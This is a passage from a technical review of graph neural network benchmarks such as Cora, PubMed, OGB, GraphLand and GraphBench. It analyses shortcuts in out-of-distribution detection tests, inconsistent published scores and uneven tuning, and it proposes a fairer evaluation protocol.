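| Amazon Photo | 8 | 238,162 | 149,168 | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| Coauthor CS | 15 | 163,788 | 92,802 | 56.7% | 56.7% |

The counts list every edge once in each direction. The last column is an inference about how the random graphs arose. Suppose the generator divides the nodes into $C$ blocks of equal size, one for each class. It links pairs within a block at 1.5 times the original graph's density and pairs in different blocks at half that density. The expected share of edges that remain is then

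$$\frac{1}{C}\times 1.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\times 0.5 = 0.5 + \frac{1}{C}$$

This matches all five graphs closely. If the blocks had followed Cora's real classes, which range from 180 to 818 papers, 68% of the edges should have remained. The blocks therefore probably ignore the classes, and only about 18% of the new edges join papers of the same class, compared with about 80% of the real citations.

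The number of links is only a weak clue on Cora. The average drops from 3.9 to 2.5, but papers with two or three links are common in both versions. Agreement between neighbours is a much stronger clue. If every paper had three neighbours, each with an 80% chance of sharing its class in the original graph and an 18% chance in the rewired one, counting the neighbours that share a paper's class would give an AUROC of about 95%, roughly the same as GOLD and TIDE. This calculation assumes that the true classes are known and that neighbours are independent, so a real detector would do worse with the same rule. Still, a high score on this test does not require a sophisticated detector.

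A visualisation in *What Information Matters?* provides published evidence that the edges alone carry a clue. TIDE's edge-only helper clearly separates original from rewired Cora, while the word-only helper does not. The edge-only helper is a GCN whose input is 1 for every node, so its first layer starts from

$$\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

This depends only on how many links a node and its neighbours have. The helper can therefore separate the groups without using the papers' contents, although the paper gives no AUROC for it.

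Mixed features are even easier to detect, because only the altered papers have fractional values. A rule that flags every paper with a fraction would have an AUROC of almost 100%. If each paper's features are first rescaled to add up to one, the rule can instead flag papers whose non-zero values are not all equal. Mixing also tends to shorten the feature vector. For example, mixing (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the proportions 0.3 and 0.7 gives a vector of length 0.76 instead of 1. Shorter inputs tend to produce smaller logits, which indicate an unfamiliar input under the energy score.

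Anomaly detection had a very similar problem. In 2022 Yihong Huang and others found that two simple measures, a node's number of links and the length of its feature vector, could detect the artificial outliers researchers had injected into graphs like these. Researchers usually make structural outliers by linking every member of a small group to every other. In a group of 15, each node then has at least 14 links, far more than the average in Cora.

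The procedure for making a feature outlier takes a random sample of nodes and copies the features of the one least similar to the target. When features are 0 or 1, the squared distance between two papers is the sum of their word counts minus twice the number of words they share. The squared distance from a 15-word paper to a 10-word paper is 25 if they share no words, while the squared distance to a 30-word paper is 41 even if they share two. The procedure therefore tends to select papers with many words, whose feature vectors have large norms.

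These findings do not prove that GNNSafe or its successors rely on such clues. Testing this would require adding link counts, feature length and neighbour similarity as baselines. The comparisons with NODESAFE, GOLD and TIDE include none of these.

Duplicates could create another shortcut, since an ID test node will look familiar if the training set contains a copy of it. In *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues (2026) include Chameleon and Squirrel among their nine datasets, although they acknowledge in a footnote that duplicated nodes cause leakage.

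### When does score propagation help?

Averaging scores over neighbours helps when ID nodes link mostly to ID nodes and OOD nodes to OOD nodes. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived a condition for this. In their model, two nodes from the same group have a link with probability $\eta_{\text{intra}}$, and two nodes from different groups have one with probability $\eta_{\text{inter}}$. If each group has $N_s$ nodes, adding up the neighbours' scores multiplies the average gap between the groups by

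$$N_s(\eta_{\text{intra}} - \eta_{\text{inter}})$$

The gap therefore grows only if $\eta_{\text{intra}} - \eta_{\text{inter}} > 1/N_s$, the condition in their theorem. If links between the groups are as common as links within them, propagation is likely to be useless or harmful.

In one of their examples, six nodes start with a perfect ranking and end with an error rate of 100%. This happens, for instance, in a ring where ID and OOD nodes alternate. If the ID nodes start at 1 and the OOD nodes at 0, averaging each node's score with those of its two neighbours gives the ID nodes 0.33 and the OOD nodes 0.67. In their other example, most links stay within a group and the error rate falls from 33% to 16%.

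GNNSafe averages scores instead of adding them up, so it needs a slightly different calculation. Suppose that each score has an independent random error, that a node has $d$ neighbours, and that a share $h$ of them belong to its own group. One step of GNNSafe's rule multiplies the gap between the groups by $h$ and the size of the random error by $\tfrac12\sqrt{1+1/d}$. The step helps if

$$h > \tfrac12\sqrt{1+\tfrac1d}$$

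For a node with four neighbours, more than 56% of them must belong to its own group.

The usual tests satisfy this condition easily. Rewired nodes and nodes with mixed features are in a separate copy of the graph, so all their neighbours are OOD too and $h$ is exactly 1. Withheld classes stay in the original graph, but homophily keeps their papers together. The published AUROCs show what propagation adds to the plain energy score:

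| Test | Cora, energy only | Cora, GNNSafe | Photo, energy only | Photo, GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewired edges | 71.7 | 87.5 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| Mixed features | 86.2 | 93.4 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| Withheld classes | 91.4 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 97.4 |

On Cora, propagation adds 16 points on rewired edges and 7 on mixed features, where the OOD nodes are in a separate graph from the ID nodes. It adds only 1.4 on withheld classes, where both are in the same graph. On Photo, however, the largest gain is on withheld classes. This may be because Photo's products have many more neighbours to average over, and because the energy score alone already did very well on the copies with rewired edges or mixed features.

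Propagation also accounts for much of the progress on Cora. In *What Information Matters?*, propagation raised an ordinary classifier's average AUROC from 83.1% to 91.2%. Changing only the training objective, to discourage the network from storing information irrelevant to the labels, raised the AUROC to 86.9%.

If OOD nodes were scattered at random, as in the graphs that Cai and colleagues generate, ID and OOD nodes would have the same mixture of neighbours. Under the simplified model above, propagation would then always make detection slightly worse, because it would halve the gap but reduce the random error by less than half. Random scattering would be a useful test for detecting unusual individual nodes, such as hijacked accounts in an otherwise normal network, but the clustering in the usual tests is realistic for a new research field whose papers cite one another.

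Sun and colleagues propose adding links among training nodes, which are known to be ID. They choose training nodes with many links to confidently classified nodes and few to nodes classified with low confidence, and link all the chosen nodes to one another. Scores from familiar parts of the graph then spread to more of the ID test nodes.

### PubMed runs out of classes

PubMed has only three classes, so it can't be used for a test that combines withheld classes with outlier exposure. Such a test needs at least four classes: two for the classifier to learn from, one for the exposure examples, and one for the OOD test nodes.

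*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* nevertheless reports results for this test on PubMed, with and without exposure. It describes the split as two ID classes and one OOD class. But according to *What Information Matters?*, one class was used for exposure and another for testing, which left only one for training. The 2026 paper therefore drops the test.

The two descriptions may refer to the same split. The 2024 paper also gives Cora four ID classes, while the dataset tables in *GOLD* list three ID classes with 904 papers and three OOD classes with 986. The remaining class, neural networks, probably supplied the exposure examples. If the 2024 paper counts the exposure class as ID on PubMed too, only one class remains for training. Otherwise, the exposure examples would have to come from the test class or one of the ID classes.

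A classifier trained on one class can be right every time by giving every paper the same label. It need not learn which words distinguish one topic from another, so there is little reason to expect its energies to reflect whether a topic is familiar. The detectors did better than chance, with an AUROC of 85.7% for MSP and 93.8% for NODESAFE, but these scores may not measure the same ability as those on Cora. The simplest solution is to train on two classes, test on the third and leave out exposure. Repeating this with each of the three classes as the test class would also show how much the scores depend on that choice.

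### Training on the kind of outlier used in the test

Outlier exposure may use examples from the same generator as the test nodes, which would make the test too easy. GNNSafe's published results on Cora are consistent with this. Exposure lowered FPR95 from 73.2% to 53.5% on rewired edges and from 38.9% to 27.7% on mixed features. On withheld classes, where the exposure examples come from a different class than the test nodes, FPR95 rose from 30.8% to 34.1%. In the 2026 rerun, exposure helped in all three tests, by 17 and 20 points on the two altered copies but by less than four on withheld classes.

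This pattern could also arise because withheld classes are harder to represent with a few examples. A direct test would be to train a detector on rewired nodes and test it on nodes with mixed features, or the reverse. The published comparisons of NODESAFE, GOLD and TIDE do not include such a test, so the size of this distortion is unknown.

An experiment in *GOLD* comes closer, because it keeps the detector the same and replaces its artificial outliers with the usual exposure examples:

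| Dataset | FPR95, artificial outliers | FPR95, usual exposure examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.8 | 21.5 |
| Twitch | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 80.6 | 68.9 |

Real exposure examples helped only on ogbn-arxiv, where they come from the years between the training and test papers and so probably resemble the test papers. Someone maintaining a classifier might well have such papers, so this advantage can be legitimate. It would not exist for a sudden change with no earlier examples.

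The test outliers may also have guided the choice of TIDE's settings. *What Information Matters?* shows how TIDE's scores vary with three settings, on two test sets each. In all six cases, the reported result is the one with the lowest FPR95 on the test outliers, though the paper does not specify which data it used to choose the settings. The effect of the choice seems modest on rewired Cora, where the chosen setting gave 23.3% and the other five gave 24.8% to 26.2%.

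### One choice of classes, a few seeds and copied scores

There are 140 ways to divide Cora's seven classes into three ID classes, three OOD classes and one exposure class. The published comparisons use only one of these splits, and readers can infer which one from the class sizes, as explained earlier.

On CiteSeer, the same reasoning suggests that the ID classes are agents and human-computer interface, and the OOD classes are artificial intelligence, machine learning and information retrieval. Agents and artificial intelligence overlap, so it may be reasonable for a detector to accept some artificial intelligence papers as ID. Another choice of classes could make the test much easier or harder. The effect on the ranking of GNNSafe, NODESAFE, GOLD and TIDE is unknown, because their comparisons keep the choice fixed.

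The test sets are also small. Cora's test with withheld classes has 316 ID papers, so the 16 that look least familiar to the detector determine the FPR95 threshold. A different sample of ID papers could move the threshold noticeably, and running more random seeds on the same papers would not reveal this variation.

Scores for the same detector on the same tests differ greatly between papers. *What Information Matters?* reran four detectors with three seeds each. The table compares the average FPR95 in those runs with the earlier published averages.

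| Detector | Cora, earlier | Cora, rerun | Twitch, earlier | Twitch, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | 47.4 | 50.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| NODESAFE | 26.0 | 29.2 | 47.0 | 80.6 |
| GNNSafe++ | 38.4 | 37.3 | 33.6 | 29.8 |
| NODESAFE++ | 20.2 | 42.5 | 3.4 | 34.5 |

The versions marked ++ use outlier exposure. On both datasets, NODESAFE++ beats GNNSafe++ in the earlier results but loses to it in the rerun. TIDE's largest claimed gain, 34 points on Twitch, comes from comparing its 46.6% with NODESAFE's rerun score. Compared with NODESAFE's original 47.0%, TIDE gains less than half a point. The 2026 paper attributes the discrepancies to possible differences in software and data and to unavailable settings.

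Unstable training explains some of the discrepancy. On rewired Cora, the rerun of NODESAFE++ had an FPR95 of 45.1 ± 32.6 over three seeds, so the standard error of the mean is about 19 points. On PubMed with mixed features, NODESAFE without exposure had an FPR95 of 50.8 ± 41.9 and an AUROC of 89.0 ± 11.3. Two successful runs near 27% FPR95 and one failed run near 99% would produce those figures. The mean may then be far from the result of every run, as with the GAT's failed runs on Amazon Photo, and three seeds are too few to estimate how often training fails.

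Papers copy other baseline scores from earlier papers, along with any mistakes. For three baselines on Twitch (Mahalanobis, GKDE and OE), the scores reported as averages over the Spanish, French and Russian networks are identical to those for the Russian network alone. The same figures appear in the comparisons with NODESAFE in 2024, GOLD in 2025 and TIDE in 2026. Averaging all three networks lowers the AUROC of Mahalanobis from 55.7% to 47.2%, below the plain energy score's 51.2%. The mistake does not affect the ranking of the leading detectors, because none of these baselines was close to them.

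*What Information Matters?* lists an AUROC of 87.28% and an FPR95 of 6.98% for GOLD on PubMed with mixed features, which cannot both be right. At that FPR95, 95% of the ID nodes score as more familiar than 93.02% of the OOD nodes, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 93.02%, or 88.4%. The AUROC and AUPR columns were probably swapped, which would make the AUROC 98.49%. If they were also swapped in the results for rewired PubMed, GOLD beats TIDE there by 97.8% to 97.3%, instead of trailing it by nine points.

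### Do the rankings hold under other shifts?

Even within Cora, the order of the leading detectors depends on the test. TIDE beats GOLD on mixed features, while GOLD leads on rewired edges and especially on withheld classes. The order can also change with the metric. On rewired Cora, DeGEM does better than TIDE on FPR95 (18.9% against 23.3%, where lower is better) but worse on AUROC (92.0% against 95.2%). A detector's place in an overall ranking therefore depends partly on which tests and metrics researchers include.

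The order on ogbn-arxiv is the same as for the averages on Cora, but the differences are much smaller. These are the published averages without outlier exposure:

| Detector | Cora, FPR95 | ogbn-arxiv, FPR95 | ogbn-arxiv, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.4 | 90.6 | 63.9 |
| GNNSafe | 47.4 | 87.0 | 71.1 |
| NODESAFE | 26.0 | 84.3 | 72.4 |
| TIDE | 20.1 | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| GOLD | 17.8 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

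From GNNSafe to GOLD, FPR95 falls by 30 points on Cora and six on ogbn-arxiv. The methods rank in the same order on ogbn-arxiv, where nobody altered the papers, which is some evidence that the newer methods contain real improvements. But a detector that accepts more than 80% of the later papers would be a poor warning system for a classifier trained on older ones, though accepting them is not always a mistake, because many belong to familiar classes.

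Structural shifts can also favour different models. Bazhenov and colleagues found that simpler models often outperformed more sophisticated ones under their popularity, locality and density shifts. The nodes in these shifts keep their original words and links, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising fractional features or a random graph.

Unlike a single natural dataset, a synthetic test lets researchers isolate one kind of change and vary its strength to see when a detector begins to respond. Moving from the German Twitch network to the Russian one changes the users, their features and their links together, so a good score does not show which change the detector responded to. Rewiring Cora changes the links but not the words, so any success must come from the links.

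Better generators can remove some of the clues that particular generators leave in the altered graphs. Cai and colleagues' edge swaps, which replace pairs of links such as A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, already preserve link counts and homophily. For mixed features, a generator could take each word's 0 or 1 from one of the two papers instead of averaging them, and match the original number of words. A detector that still flagged the altered nodes would have to use something other than link counts, homophily, fractional values or feature length.

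## Should these datasets be repaired, replaced or kept?

Newer graphs are better for finding out which model works best in practice, because cleaning cannot give Cora the size and variety of industrial data. Cora and a few of the others are worth keeping for controlled experiments that need little compute, once their duplicates are removed. The case for keeping the two Coauthor graphs is weakest, since an MLP seems to do as well on them as a GCN when labels are plentiful. Switching datasets is not enough, because the newer collections repeat some of the old faults, especially uneven tuning.

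### Larger graphs and more realistic splits

In 2020, *Open Graph Benchmark* (OGB) introduced 15 datasets, including five for predicting properties of nodes. Two of these five are ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products. Larger test sets allow more precise comparisons between models. For example, if exactly one of two models is right on 8% of the test papers, the 95% margin of error for their difference in accuracy is about 1.8 points on the 1,000 test papers of the Planetoid split, but about 0.3 points on the roughly 47,000 test papers of ogbn-arxiv.

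OGB also replaced random splits with ones that imitate a use of the model. On ogbn-arxiv, models train on papers up to 2017, use those from 2018 for validation and take the test on later ones. On ogbn-products, the best-selling 8% of products are for training, the next 2% for validation and the rest for testing, on the reasoning that people label the most important products first. The split of ogbn-proteins is by species. For each dataset, the OGB team also ran one GNN on a random split with the same proportions:

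| Dataset | Model and measure | Realistic split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | GCN, accuracy | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| ogbn-products | GraphSAGE, accuracy | 78.5 | 88.2 |
| ogbn-proteins | GraphSAGE, AUROC | 77.7 | 87.8 |

Random splits make a model look better than it would be in use. These results can't show whether random splits also favour the wrong model, because they cover only one model per dataset. The time split also leaves some leakage. Papers from 2019 onwards are in the graph during training, and the OGB baselines treat citations as undirected, so information can still pass from later papers to earlier ones.

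### Industrial data and unseen nodes

In *GraphLand*, Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2024) object that OGB hardly widened the range of applications, since three of its five node datasets are citation networks and a fourth is a co-purchase graph. Their alternative has 14 datasets built from ten graphs, each with between 11,800 and 2.9 million nodes. The tasks include detecting fraudulent reviews and predicting traffic speed on road segments or how often people click on advertisements. The features are mostly numbers and categories, such as a road's length or a product's colour, instead of text.

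Every dataset has two random splits, with 10% or 50% of the nodes for training. Ten datasets also have a split by time with the same proportions as the larger random split. In an inductive version of the time split, the later nodes are missing from the training graph altogether. The test nodes are the same in both versions, so comparing them measures what a model gains from having the test nodes in the graph during training. These are results for the model that did best on each dataset:

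| Dataset | Model | Random split | Time split | Time split, unseen nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' home regions (accuracy) | Graph transformer | 50.1 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| Fashion product categories (accuracy) | Graph transformer | 79.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| Views of Twitch users (R²) | GCN | 77.1 | 68.2 | 63.6 |
| Advertisement clicks (R²) | GAT | 35.7 | 39.2 | 37.2 |

The transformer here attends only to a node's neighbours. R² is the percentage of variance a model explains. Hiding the later nodes lowers scores by two to almost eight points in these rows, though some of the drop may come from training on a smaller, sparser graph.

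The ranking of models is much more stable than their scores. In the main comparison, the same model comes first in all three settings on six of the ten datasets, and several of the changes on the others are near ties. The exception is a dataset of crowdsourcing workers, where the task is to predict who was banned. The GAT leads on the random split, the GCN on the time split, and boosted decision trees on unseen nodes. On unseen nodes, the trees, which also receive averages, minima and maxima of the neighbours' features, have an average precision of 45.5%, compared with 32.4% for the GCN. A random split therefore often identifies the best model, but someone who relied on it for this task would have deployed the GAT, which does not lead in either of the other settings.

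### Starting from applications

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to change their goals as well as their data. They argue that graph learning will lose relevance unless its benchmarks come from problems that matter outside the field and are naturally represented as graphs, such as chip design, relational databases and combinatorial optimisation. Anyone proposing a benchmark should explain why the edges ought to help and report well-tuned baselines that don't use them. Another useful baseline would link nodes only by the similarity of their features. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also propose competitions with hidden test sets.

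One objection to citation networks is that similar wording might indicate a paper's category better than citations do. Results on Cora suggest the opposite when labels are few, since label propagation beats the best feature-only method by 16 points. A graph linking papers with similar wording would allow a fairer test, because a method using it could also learn from the unlabelled papers.

In their own experiment, they replaced the chemical bonds in three OGB molecular datasets with a fixed pattern of links unrelated to the molecule. In five of nine comparisons, the GNN did as well or better with the arbitrary links. But they used only three seeds, and one result had a standard deviation of 12.4 points, so a tie is weak evidence that the bonds are useless. Coupette and colleagues ran each version of one of these datasets, MolHIV, 100 times and found that GNNs did significantly better with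 the real bonds than with random ones.

Ten of the 12 people who wrote the position paper later helped build *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 38 datasets, split by time or problem size where that makes sense. At least 30 consist of generated graphs, including 21 for imitating classic graph algorithms. The three datasets closest to a standard node benchmark are graphs of users of the social network Bluesky. The model predicts how many likes, replies and reposts a user's future posts will receive. All its inputs come from before the period it predicts, which rules out the leakage that remains in ogbn-arxiv.

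It is harder to tell whether the edges matter on Bluesky. On the graph of who quotes whom, the rank correlation between predicted and actual replies is 0.18 for an MLP, 0.19 for a plain GNN and 0.36 for GIN+, a GNN with normalisation, residual connections and extra layers. The largest gain comes with those additions, but the comparison doesn't include an MLP with the same additions. GraphLand's comparison is better controlled, because its MLP and GNNs differ in architecture only in the step that combines neighbours.

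In GraphBench's optimisation tasks, the "graph-free" baselines receive some of the graph information they are supposed to lack. The listed settings for the MLP and for DeepSets, which treats the nodes as an unordered set, include encodings computed from random walks along the edges. The nodes have no features of their own, so the models need some other input.

### Old faults in the new benchmarks

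Tuning is uneven in the new collections too. GraphBench has a sensible tuning procedure that tries 60 combinations of settings, trains most of them briefly and continues only with the promising ones. Stoll and colleagues used it only on the three datasets about solvers for logical formulas because they lacked the computing power to do more. On one optimisation task without such tuning, a plain GIN had an average error of 0.491, and GIN+ had 0.021. The two models also differ in depth, batch size and learning-rate schedule, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from GIN+'s design.

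GraphLand tuned the boosted trees with 100 trials each, while the GNNs had a fixed architecture and 15 combinations of learning rate and dropout. Bazhenov and colleagues found in preliminary runs that other reasonable architecture settings made little difference. Still, the extra search may have helped the trees with neighbour features, which came first on four of the 14 datasets. On both road networks, even XGBoost, a tree method with no access to the edges, did at least as well as every GNN on the smaller random split. Adding neighbours' features improved another tree method, LightGBM, by about three points there, so the roads' connections are useful, but the need for a GNN remains unproven.

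OGB's first baselines had even less tuning, with a fixed width, two or three layers and a choice of two dropout rates. Weak baselines can stay in use for years. On PCQM4Mv2, a later OGB dataset of molecules, papers long compared graph transformers with a GNN whose error was 0.1195. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues retuned that GNN, made it six times larger and added structural features, which lowered its error to 0.0898. This closed about four fifths of the gap to the best transformer in their comparison, which had an error of 0.0832. Some of the improvement comes from the larger size, but the final network was in the same size range as the transformers.

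Much of this depends on how much computation a dataset requires. Training on the whole of ogbn-products took a graphics processor with 33 gigabytes of memory. On the largest GraphLand graph, several methods ran out of memory or exceeded the 24-hour limit, and the models that could run had five seeds instead of ten. Datasets that require this much computation therefore encourage small searches and few repetitions, two of the faults that made results on Cora unreliable.

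Researchers can also overfit a public leaderboard. For OGB, they run the test themselves and submit the score, so nothing stops them from checking test scores many times. The larger test sets limit how much they can gain by luck. In the earlier example of 20 equally good variants, the bias would fall from about 1.2 points to 0.2 with 47,000 test papers. But a larger test set doesn't stop researchers from favoring designs that suit one particular shift, such as the one from 2017 to 2019, and none of these papers measures that effect.

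Language models may have read the text of ogbn-arxiv, although the tests described earlier found no clear sign that older models had memorised it. GraphLand is less exposed because its features are mostly not text, but its files have been public since 2024 and some of the underlying data for longer. GraphBench's generated graphs have an advantage because anyone can produce new ones. Its Bluesky data may change when users ask for their posts to be erased, since the benchmark is supposed to reflect those deletions. Unless papers state which version they used, their results could come from slightly different graphs, as already happens with CiteSeer.

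### Which of the old graphs deserve to stay?

Coupette and colleagues recommend sorting datasets one by one into those to keep, those to "realign" with a better task or better data, and those to retire. Of the 13 graph-classification datasets they examined with RINGS, they would keep three, realign five and retire five. COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks, needs its graphs, since GNNs did significantly better on the original than on every altered version. Coupette and colleagues would still retire it because the distances between its nodes vary too little, in the graph and in the features, for researchers to learn much about a method from it.

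Katsman and colleagues recommend Cora because the GCN still outperforms the MLP by a wide margin there when both models have all the features. But Cora also has duplicates, class names among its features and only 2,708 nodes, and *Open Graph Benchmark* treats all three as flaws.

Duplicates are easy to merge, and class names are legitimate features, but Cora's small size permanently limits how fine a difference it can detect. If the words alone are enough for the task, as seems to be the case on the Coauthor graphs, no cleaning will make the edges necessary. Cora's need for a graph therefore matters more than its duplicates, as long as nobody uses Cora to settle differences of half a point.

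The number of labels has to be part of the decision as well, because PubMed seems to need its citations with 60 labels but not with thousands. A reasonable sorting would be:

| Dataset | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | Repair and keep | Edges help with few labels and with many |
| CiteSeer | Repair and use as a second check | Edges help, but nearly 5% of nodes are duplicates |
| PubMed | Keep for tests with few labels | The MLP catches up when labels are plentiful |
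| Amazon Computers and Photo | Keep, with strong simple baselines | Edges help, but fixed propagation can match tuned GNNs |
| Coauthor CS and Physics | Retire for comparing node classifiers | Edges add little with few labels and nothing visible with many |

The best argument for keeping any of these datasets is that researchers can run many experiments on them. In 2016, a GCN took four seconds to train on Cora. At that speed, trying 50 settings on each of 100 splits takes less than six hours, while tuning one GCN on an industrial graph can take more than a day. Cora is a good place to check whether a new component has any effect, and to isolate that effect, before testing it on larger data.

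### A protocol for the old graphs

Someone who has to use these datasets can avoid most of the known faults, though each step leaves some untouched.

| Step | Fault it removes | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | Labels copied from training papers to test papers | Wrong labels, undiscovered copies |
| Fix the protocol in advance | Mixed label counts and dataset versions, choices based on test scores | Years of earlier research on the same public labels |
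| Use 100 shared splits | A lucky or unlucky draw of labels | The narrow range of papers in the graph, unrealistic random splits |
| Give every model an equal search | Baselines with worse tuning than the new model | Models that need more trials than others, ranges that suit one model |
| Include an MLP and label propagation | Credit to a GNN for what words or links achieve alone | Doubt about whether fixed propagation would be enough |
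| Report paired differences | Variation that affects both models equally | A bug or leak that helps one model on every split |

Duplicate papers should be merged before the data is split, and their word features should be left unchanged, unlike in CoraR. Merging alone would leave 2,689 papers in Cora and 3,246 in CiteSeer. If copies of a paper have different labels, the simplest option is to keep the paper in the graph but exclude it from training and scoring. The list of merged papers should be public so that others can build the same graph.

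A fixed protocol specifies the dataset version, the number of nodes, whether training includes the test nodes, and how many labels are used for training and validation. When labels are few, the 2018 choice of 20 training and 30 validation nodes per class is still sensible. The protocol also needs to define "GCN", because two models with that name can be very different. On the Roman Empire graph, an earlier study reported 73.7% for a GCN with extra layers, while Bechler-Speicher and colleagues got 44.4% without those layers. They kept the earlier study's settings instead of retuning, so the difference may be exaggerated.

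The 100 splits should be published as downloadable lists of nodes, and every model should run on all of them. A validation paper in one split is usually a test paper in another, so researchers who choose settings by average validation accuracy over many splits use the labels of most of the test papers. Tuning separately within each split avoids this, and Cora is small enough to make it practical. On larger graphs, researchers can set aside a test set before any tuning, as Klicpera and colleagues did, but the result then depends on which papers are in that set.

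Fifty hyperparameter trials per model and split would be a reasonable budget, with the same limit on training time for every model. Every GNN should have the option of normalisation and residual connections, so that a new model can't win just because it is the only one with them. The MLP needs the same search, including weak weight penalties. Label propagation has few settings and needs almost no compute. Adding SGC as a baseline would show how much a trained GNN contributes beyond fixed propagation.

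For the final comparison, researchers should report the mean difference between two models over the splits, its spread, and the number of splits each model wins. An interval computed from the splits alone is too narrow for claims about other papers, because the test sets overlap almost completely. Researchers can correct for this by also calculating the difference for each paper. With 350 labelled papers per split, each Cora paper is in the test set in about 87 of 100 splits. If model A classifies it correctly in 80 of those splits and model B in 63, the difference for that paper is about 0.2. The standard error of the overall lead is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of papers. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the margin of error on Cora is about 0.9 points, or somewhat more because models tend to classify linked papers correctly or incorrectly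 together. Running more splits would hardly reduce this margin.
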